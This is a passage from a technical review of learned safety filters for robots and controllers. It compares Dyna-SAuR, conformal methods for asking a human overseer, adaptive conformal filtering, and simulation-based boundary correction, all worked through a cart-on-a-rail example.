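Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter inside a learned model of the system. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It treats a state and action as acceptable if the state is not a failure and the model is sufficiently certain what will follow. In simulated runs, the filter earns 1 for each acceptable step. The run ends at the first unacceptable one, with a penalty of 1/(1 − η), where η is a discount factor just below 1. If that happens after T steps, the total is

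(1 − 2η^T) / (1 − η)

With η at 0.99, this is about −81 if failure comes after 10 steps, 27 after 100 and 99 after 500, so the filter learns to postpone failure for as long as possible. A separate penalty discourages it from forbidding more actions than necessary.

The controller then learns on the real system with this filter running, and the data it collects improve the model. More states then count as certain, so the next filter allows a larger region. Dyna-SAuR keeps updating its filter with data from its own operation, which Seo and colleagues did not do with UNISafe. The allowed region can still stop growing if the controller stays among familiar states, because the filter's reward does not favour visiting new ones.

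In tests on a simulated pole balanced on a cart and a simulated two-legged walker, Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than state-of-the-art safe-learning methods, with equal or better performance. The filter has to pass an evaluation in the learned model before it controls the real system, so a bad filter could pass if the model is wrong but has low estimated uncertainty.

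### A wrong boundary on the cart

Whether these schemes can correct a wrong boundary depends on what the team gives them.

| Scheme | Needed in advance | Deliberate data collection | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castañeda and colleagues | A nominal model, a valid B, a bound on irregularity, and one reliable safe action at the start | Before the filter becomes infeasible | Given |
| Capone and colleagues | A valid B with a margin, and bounds on irregularity and the rate of change | Once no action passes strictly | Given |
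| Dual-gatekeeper | A safe backup policy, the form of the model, and bounds on its parameters and disturbances | At any time, if safe and within budget | Calculated from the failure states |
| Brunke and colleagues | A nominal model, its maximum error, and the safe region | None | Given |
| Dyna-SAuR | The failure states and some initial data | None beyond the controller's own exploration | Calculated from the failure states |

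Suppose again that the team knows where the rail ends but assumes half the true braking strength, so it places the edge for a speed of 0.5 m/s at 0.80 m. The three schemes that take B as given can learn precisely how braking affects it, but they keep enforcing the edge at 0.80 m. The team could use the true braking strength from the logs to build a new B, but none of the schemes does this itself. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a region that is easy to control and enlarging it as data arrive, but they do not test the idea.

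Dual-gatekeeper corrects this error because it recalculates its plans from the rail's end and the measured brakes. Dyna-SAuR can also correct it if its data include hard braking. If the data contain no braking harder than 0.5 m/s², the model's uncertainty may be low only for gentle stops. The edge would then be at 0.75 m until the controller braked harder.

Suppose the team doesn't know where the rail ends and has only the overseer's takeovers. Schemes that receive B_fit inherit its error, as adaptive filters do. Dual-gatekeeper and Dyna-SAuR need a list of failure states, so the team might declare every position beyond 0.80 m a failure. Both would add the 0.10 m stopping distance, which would move the edge at 0.5 m/s to 0.70 m. The overseer had already allowed for that distance when she chose where to brake, so the filter would count it twice.

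If the team instead believed that the rail ended at 1.05 m, both would let the cart roll off the end, and so would an adaptive filter.

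## Getting the missing labels from people, random release and simulation

A filter trained on takeovers lacks labels for the actions it blocks. The team can get these labels by letting a few of those actions through on the real cart, asking a person what she would have done, or running the actions in a simulator. Each method leaves different errors in the boundary.

### Random release

In random release, the filter lets through a random selection of the actions it would otherwise block and logs each outcome with the action's probability of release. This makes reweighting possible again, because every such action has a known chance of getting through.

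Suppose the filter blocks 10,000 attempts and releases 1 per cent of them at random. The team sees about 100 outcomes, and each one counts for 100 attempts. If three released runs end in a fall, the estimate is 300 falls among the 10,000 attempts. Such estimates are right on average but noisy. With a true failure rate of 3 per cent, their standard deviation is about 170 falls.

Even if none of the 100 released runs fails, the failure rate may be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when r is about 3 per cent. The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent. To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 releases without a failure, which means 300,000 blocked attempts if 1 per cent are released.

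A system must be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing such a test. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the team would expect three falls in 3,000 releases and would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At a true rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be only 74 per cent.

The bound also describes an average over the blocked attempts, in the mix that occurred. If most of them would have taken the cart to 0.81 m, a record without failures is little evidence about what happens at 0.89 m.

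#### Designing a release on the cart

In a useful release, the cart holds 0.5 m/s up to a chosen position and then brakes fully. If the filter just did not intervene, a controller that keeps pushing forward would drive every released cart off the end, and the falls would not show where the last safe braking point was.

Random release also has to apply to whole runs. Suppose the filter checks an action every 0.05 seconds and gives each one an independent 1 per cent chance of release. At full speed the cart moves 2.5 cm between checks, so it would need four releases in a row to get from 0.75 to 0.85 m. That would happen about once in 100 million attempts.

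The risk depends on how the team chooses the braking points. A team that doesn't know where the rail ends might draw them evenly from 0.80 to 1.00 m. A hundred releases would then locate the point of no return to within a few millimetres, but about 50 carts would fall. If the team can measure how much rail is left after each stop, it can work outward from 0.80 m, as SafeOpt does, and probably lose no carts. Random release is more useful when each run shows only whether the cart fell.

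#### When a release is unacceptable

Whether a release is worth its risk depends on how bad a failure is. In Wei's lending model, a success earns 1 − c and a failure loses c, so a lender who knew the chance of success would accept only if that chance were above c. If a fall is a thousand times as bad as a completed run is good, c is about 0.999.

A lender who is still learning should be more lenient, because an early success shows that later cases are worth accepting. Wei proves that, when future income counts for less than present income, the best threshold starts below c and never falls as observations accumulate. This is the lend-then-stop policy described earlier, and it doesn't require random decisions. Wei also notes that random exploration may take longer to converge, and that people may object to important decisions about them being made at random.

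Wei's theorem about the long-run average doesn't determine how large the chance of accepting should be, whether 1 per cent or 100. Wei suggests exploring during a first phase, whose share of the total shrinks towards zero, and then acting on what was learned. For a filter, this would mean concentrating releases in a supervised trial period.

If a release could injure a bystander, Wei's fixed penalty for a failure no longer applies, and random release would impose the risk on someone who never agreed to it. The team can then only bound the missing outcomes, as Valdrighi and colleagues do, or look for labels elsewhere.

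#### Softer releases

The team can reduce the damage from a failure instead of its probability. A padded buffer at the end of the rail would catch the cart, and the log would still record the overrun. If the loss from an overrun were then only ten times the gain from a completed run, c would drop to about 0.91.

A slower release is safer, but it directly tests only the slower speed. At 0.25 m/s, the fitted edge is at 0.875 m. A cart released to 0.90 m at that speed stops at 0.925 m, with 7.5 cm to spare, which shows that 0.90 m is safe at 0.25 m/s. To conclude anything about 0.5 m/s, the team has to assume that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so that the 2.5 cm stopping distance becomes 10 cm.

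A person with an emergency stop helps only if she has time to use it. If she takes half a second to react, a cart moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm in that time, which is more than the 20 cm between the fitted edge and the end of the rail. At 0.1 m/s, the cart travels 5 cm.

Her interventions censor the data again. If she stops half of the released carts because they look dangerous, the carts she leaves alone are no longer a random sample, so a weight of 100 is wrong. Liu and colleagues' study of selective labels describes the same difficulty with judges who see more than the records contain. An automatic brake that acts at a fixed, recorded position avoids this problem because the team knows which outcomes are missing.

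### Asking a person when the model is uncertain

An overseer can say what she would do in a state without the cart entering it. Her attention is limited, so the system needs a rule for when to ask her.

One such rule comes from online conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each of a model's predictions and adjusts its width as the true answers arrive. Suppose a model predicts where on the rail the overseer would start braking in each run. The score s_t is the distance between the prediction and her answer in run t, and the range contains every position within q_t of the prediction. After each answer, the width changes according to

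q_{t+1} = q_t + γ (err_t − α)

where err_t is 1 if her answer fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the team will tolerate, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1 cm, a miss raises q by 0.9 cm and a hit lowers it by 0.1 cm. The width holds steady only when one answer in ten falls outside.

This works however the overseer arrives at her answers, even if she changes her mind. The changes in q over T runs add up to γ times the difference between the number of misses and αT. As long as scores have an upper limit, q stays within fixed bounds, so the average miss rate approaches α as T grows.

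#### Intermittent quantile tracking

The basic method needs an answer at every step. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, extend it to answers that arrive only some of the time. If the answer at step t arrives with probability p_t, their method, intermittent quantile tracking (IQT), uses

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t / p_t) (err_t − α) obs_t

where obs_t is 1 if the answer arrived and 0 if it did not. Without an answer, the width stays the same. Dividing by p_t makes up for the missing answers, just as a weight of 100 makes up for the blocked attempts that the filter never released. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool for missing data.

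#### The cost of rare labels

For a constant step size and label probability, the bound that Zhao and colleagues give is

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT)

where B is the largest possible score and T the number of steps. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is (10 + 1/p)/T. The table shows how long it takes for the bound to reach 0.01.

| Label probability | Steps needed | Labels expected in that time |
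|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0 | No guarantee | 0 |

If each step is a one-minute run of the cart, a million steps take almost two years. A filter that removes nearly every reason for a takeover lowers the label probability towards the values at the bottom of the table.

The ranges produced from rare labels are useless, although the last column makes rare labels look attractive. At a probability of 0.0001, γ/p is 1,000. A single miss raises q by 900, although no score can exceed 1, and each hit then lowers it by 100. The range covers everything for about nine labels, or 90,000 steps, and then covers too little until the next miss. The average miss rate is near 10 per cent, but the width is never informative.

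Multiplying the step size by p prevents these jumps, but the bound then needs about 11 million steps to reach the same accuracy at a label probability of 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions on Amazon stock prices, with labels for 10 per cent of the steps. Dividing by p produced much wider ranges at a high learning rate. At lower rates, its ranges stayed tight and had better coverage than the other version's.

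#### A guarantee on average

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for every run, but their proof supports it only on average over the random arrival of labels. The proof holds the sequence of misses fixed, averages over which labels arrive, and then drops the average. But the misses can't be held fixed, because each label changes the width and so affects later misses.

To see the difference, suppose every score is 0.7 and q starts at 0.5, so every answer falls outside the range until the first label arrives. At a label probability of 0.0001, 13.5 per cent of 20,000-step sequences contain no label. Their miss rate is 100 per cent, which is 90 points above the 10 per cent target, but the bound for that length allows a gap of only 50 points. The 2025 paper on edge-cloud offloading describes the guarantee more carefully, as long-term expected coverage.

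The average result also assumes that, for a given input, the chance of getting a label doesn't depend on whether the prediction was wrong. A real overseer tends to intervene when the robot does something she dislikes, so her labels would over-represent misses.

### ConformalDAgger

Zhao and colleagues use IQT to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their method builds on DAgger, a standard procedure in which an expert labels the states a robot visits and the robot retrains on the growing dataset. ConformalDAgger adds a range around each predicted action:

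1. The robot predicts its next action and computes the size of the range around it.
2. If the range is larger than a threshold τ, the robot asks the expert. The expert may also step in unprompted.
3. If the expert acts, IQT updates the range.
4. After the episode, the robot retrains on the expert's actions.

In the simulated test, a robot moved a cup to the place an expert preferred, and the expert switched to a different place in the fifth deployment episode. A simulated expert stepped in at random 20 per cent of the time, so any help beyond that came from the robot's own requests. In the episode of the switch, the robot received help about 60 per cent of the time with ConformalDAgger and about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger, which requests help when several trained copies of the policy disagree. After the switch, EnsembleDAgger's miss rate reached 100 per cent and settled at 40 per cent,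 while ConformalDAgger's reached 40 per cent and settled at 20 per cent. The methods performed similarly when the expert's preference stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues had a real robot arm wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line and later switched to a zigzag. The arm requested more help after the switch. After retraining, Zhao and colleagues judged by eye that its zigzag was more distinct than those of EnsembleDAgger and another competing method.

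These tests show that the method notices when a person's preferences change. They don't show that it finds a physical boundary, and some features of the design would matter on the cart:

- **The label is a judgement.** An overseer who would brake at 0.81 m gives that answer every time, and the range settles around it. Her answers correct the boundary only if she knows something the training data lack, such as where the rail ends.
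- **Unprompted help came from a lottery.** On the real arm, the interface called on the person at random for 20 per cent of the time, so the label probability was known. Nobody knows that probability for real takeovers.
- **The threshold can silence the robot.** With a low threshold, it asked for help 70 to 80 per cent of the time even before the expert changed. With a threshold that is too high, it relies on unprompted help, and if that also stops, a range that is too narrow stays too narrow.
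- **Old data drop out.** The simulated robot kept only its 300 newest data points, so it would need the separate store for failures described earlier to remember rare ones.

The guarantee is also weak over short episodes. The simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps, and the width was reset at the start of each episode. With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and a label probability of 0.2, the bound after 100 steps would be 15 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots operate for finite periods and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful.

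Later work has looked for a better measure than the average miss rate. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) evaluates a method by its regret, the difference between the total loss of its thresholds and that of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. A threshold that swings between 0.5 and 900 can have the right miss rate, but its regret would be very large.

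### Adjusting the threshold without outside labels

Adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi) avoids the shortage of labels by having the filter check its own predictions. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a filter whose learned value V plays the same role as B on the cart. A second learned function, Q, estimates the safety value of an action. The filter normally switches to a backup policy when Q for the proposed action falls below a fixed threshold.

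After each action, the next camera image arrives and the filter computes a target R from the current margin to failure and the value V of the new state. The overestimate is max(Q − R, 0). ACoFi keeps a history of these overestimates and takes a high quantile of them, q_t, as its allowance for error. It then uses the backup whenever

Q(proposed action) < q_t + γε + (1 − γ) l_t

where l_t is the current margin to failure, ε is a small safety margin and γ is here a discount factor of 0.98. If the filter overestimates too often, the method selects a higher quantile, and after enough errors it sets q_t to infinity, which forces a switch to the backup.

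The method receives feedback at every step, so it avoids the penalty for rare labels. With the settings in the experiments, the bound on the average error reaches 0.01 after 1,700 steps. However, the method guarantees only that the next learned value stays above a computed lower limit on at least a fraction 1 − α of steps in the long run. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and don't certify that the backup policy is safe.

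The tests of ACoFi used a simulated car steering past two obstacles and CarGoal, a harder navigation task. The figures below are the average number of steps per run in which the learned value violated the safety constraint. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first task and 1,000 in the second.

| Test | Task controller alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same conditions as training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
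| Car, disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal (α = 0.1) | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

In CarGoal, the controller alone reached 5.92 goals per run, the fixed filter 1.16 and ACoFi 0.80. Violations are determined by the learned value, not by collisions, so ACoFi improved the same score it uses to adjust itself. Huriot and colleagues argue that errors in the learned value during use can be assumed to track changes in true safety.

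#### Errors it can and cannot correct

ACoFi can detect that the system no longer behaves as the filter predicts. Suppose wear has reduced the cart's maximum braking to 0.5 m/s². The filter predicts that full braking will keep B_fit constant, but when the cart is moving at 0.5 m/s, B_fit falls by about 3 cm in a tenth of a second. These overestimates of B_fit raise q_t, and the filter starts to intervene earlier.

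The method cannot detect an error that leaves successive predictions consistent with each other. If B_fit is 0.10 too low at every speed, the predicted and observed changes still match exactly. The same is true if it is 0.05 too high, until the cart rolls off the end. Because the allowance q_t is never negative, the method can make the threshold stricter than its starting rule but never looser. The edge at 0.80 m would therefore never move outward, even on a 2.00 m rail.

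### Re-running states near the boundary in simulation

A simulator can show what happens after an action that the real filter would block, and a fall in simulation does no damage. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to correct a boundary that is too strict. The robot arm moves among standing bottles and may push them, but no bottle may tilt by more than 15 degrees.

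They first collected data with a cautious policy that stepped the arm back whenever a bottle neared the limit, much as the overseer brakes at 0.81 m. The barrier function trained on these data treated many harmless contacts as unsafe, and the arm froze in crowded scenes. They then refined it:

1. Find recorded states where |B| is below a small threshold, so that the function is nearly undecided.
2. Restore the full simulated scene for each one.
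3. Apply the action that the barrier function rates safest, for up to four steps.
4. Relabel the states according to whether any bottle tipped too far, and retrain.

They repeated this for 47 batches. Restricting the first step to states with negative B would mainly correct strictness, and restricting it to positive B would mainly correct permissiveness.

Jin and colleagues trained the final function on scenes with four bottles, then tested it in simulation on 100 random runs each with 4, 10, 20 and 40 bottles. They report that it combined safety and success better than the unrefined function and three simpler methods. With the larger of two robustness margins, it had no violations with 4 or 10 bottles. In the runs that failed with 20 and 40, the average maximum tilt was 17.7 and 18.9 degrees, slightly over the limit. When pushing straight towards the goal failed, the average tilts were 68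 and 46 degrees.

In the cart example, the simulated cart would start at 0.81 m and 0.5 m/s, brake fully and stop at 0.91 m, so the takeover's label would change from unsafe to safe. Moving the edge all the way to 0.90 m would also require simulating from states such as 0.5 m/s at 0.89 m. The filtered log contains no such states, so the team would have to create them.

A short simulation can also wrongly label a doomed state safe. Suppose the cart starts at 0.92 m and brakes fully while the simulator runs four steps of 0.05 seconds. After those 0.2 seconds, the cart is at 0.995 m and still on the rail, but it goes over the end moments later. The simulation has to run until the cart would stop, which takes 0.4 seconds.

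### Sampling trajectories that barely avoid failure

Instead of starting from logged states, a team can compute the runs that come closest to failure without reaching it. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, do this with a classic result from optimal control. Let h be the margin to failure at the present moment. A run that barely stays safe touches the failure limit without crossing it, so at the moment of contact

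h = 0 and dh/dt = 0

Pontryagin's principle also determines the control the system must have used on the way there. The method finds such points of contact and integrates the motion backwards in time from each one.

On the cart, h is 1.00 − p and dh/dt is −v, so the only point of contact is a cart at rest at 1.00 m. Running time backwards under full braking gives

p = 1.00 − 0.4v²

which is the true boundary.

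Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a race car, using an eight-variable model in which failure means leaving the track. They trained networks to represent the safe set. In each training set, 60 per cent of the samples came from near the boundary, chosen either by the method or by uniform sampling around the boundary. Each number below is an average over four training runs and compares a two-layer network's safe set with a reference. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical.

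| Training length | Overlap, new sampling | Overlap, uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 epochs | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 epochs | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 70,000 epochs | 0.74 | 0.57 |

At 30,000 epochs, the failure rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent for this network, but only from 50 to 45 per cent for a three-layer one. The gap narrowed with longer training, when the failure rate reached 8 per cent, so the advantage is greatest when data or computing time is limited. In one comparison, uniform sampling produced a safe set that was too permissive. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car, so the reference is a larger trained network. The overlap therefore measures agreement with another estimate.

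The researchers also put a filter trained this way on a real car. A driver tried to race around an oval track, and the filter corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians and cut the motor torque before the turns. The car stayed on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and when the researchers simulated those inputs without the filter, the car left the track.

### What the simulator has to get right

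Both methods replace missing outcomes with a model's output, so an error in the model moves the estimated boundary. If the simulated cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the real 1.25 m/s², both methods place the boundary for a speed of 0.5 m/s at about 0.917 m. A real cart that starts braking there at that speed goes off the end at about 0.2 m/s.

The full stop from 0.40 m would reveal the wrong brakes but not a wrong rail length. If the simulated rail ends at 1.05 m, the simulator will label 0.5 m/s at 0.95 m safe in every run. Jin and colleagues and Dallas and colleagues did not have this problem, because they could define the failure exactly, as a tilt of 15 degrees or crossing the track's edge. If only a person could recognise the failure, someone would have to watch and label the simulated runs.

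The team can test the simulator on the real cart by releasing a small random sample of the blocked runs that the simulator labels safe. If 100 such releases produced no fall, the team could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of those labels are wrong.
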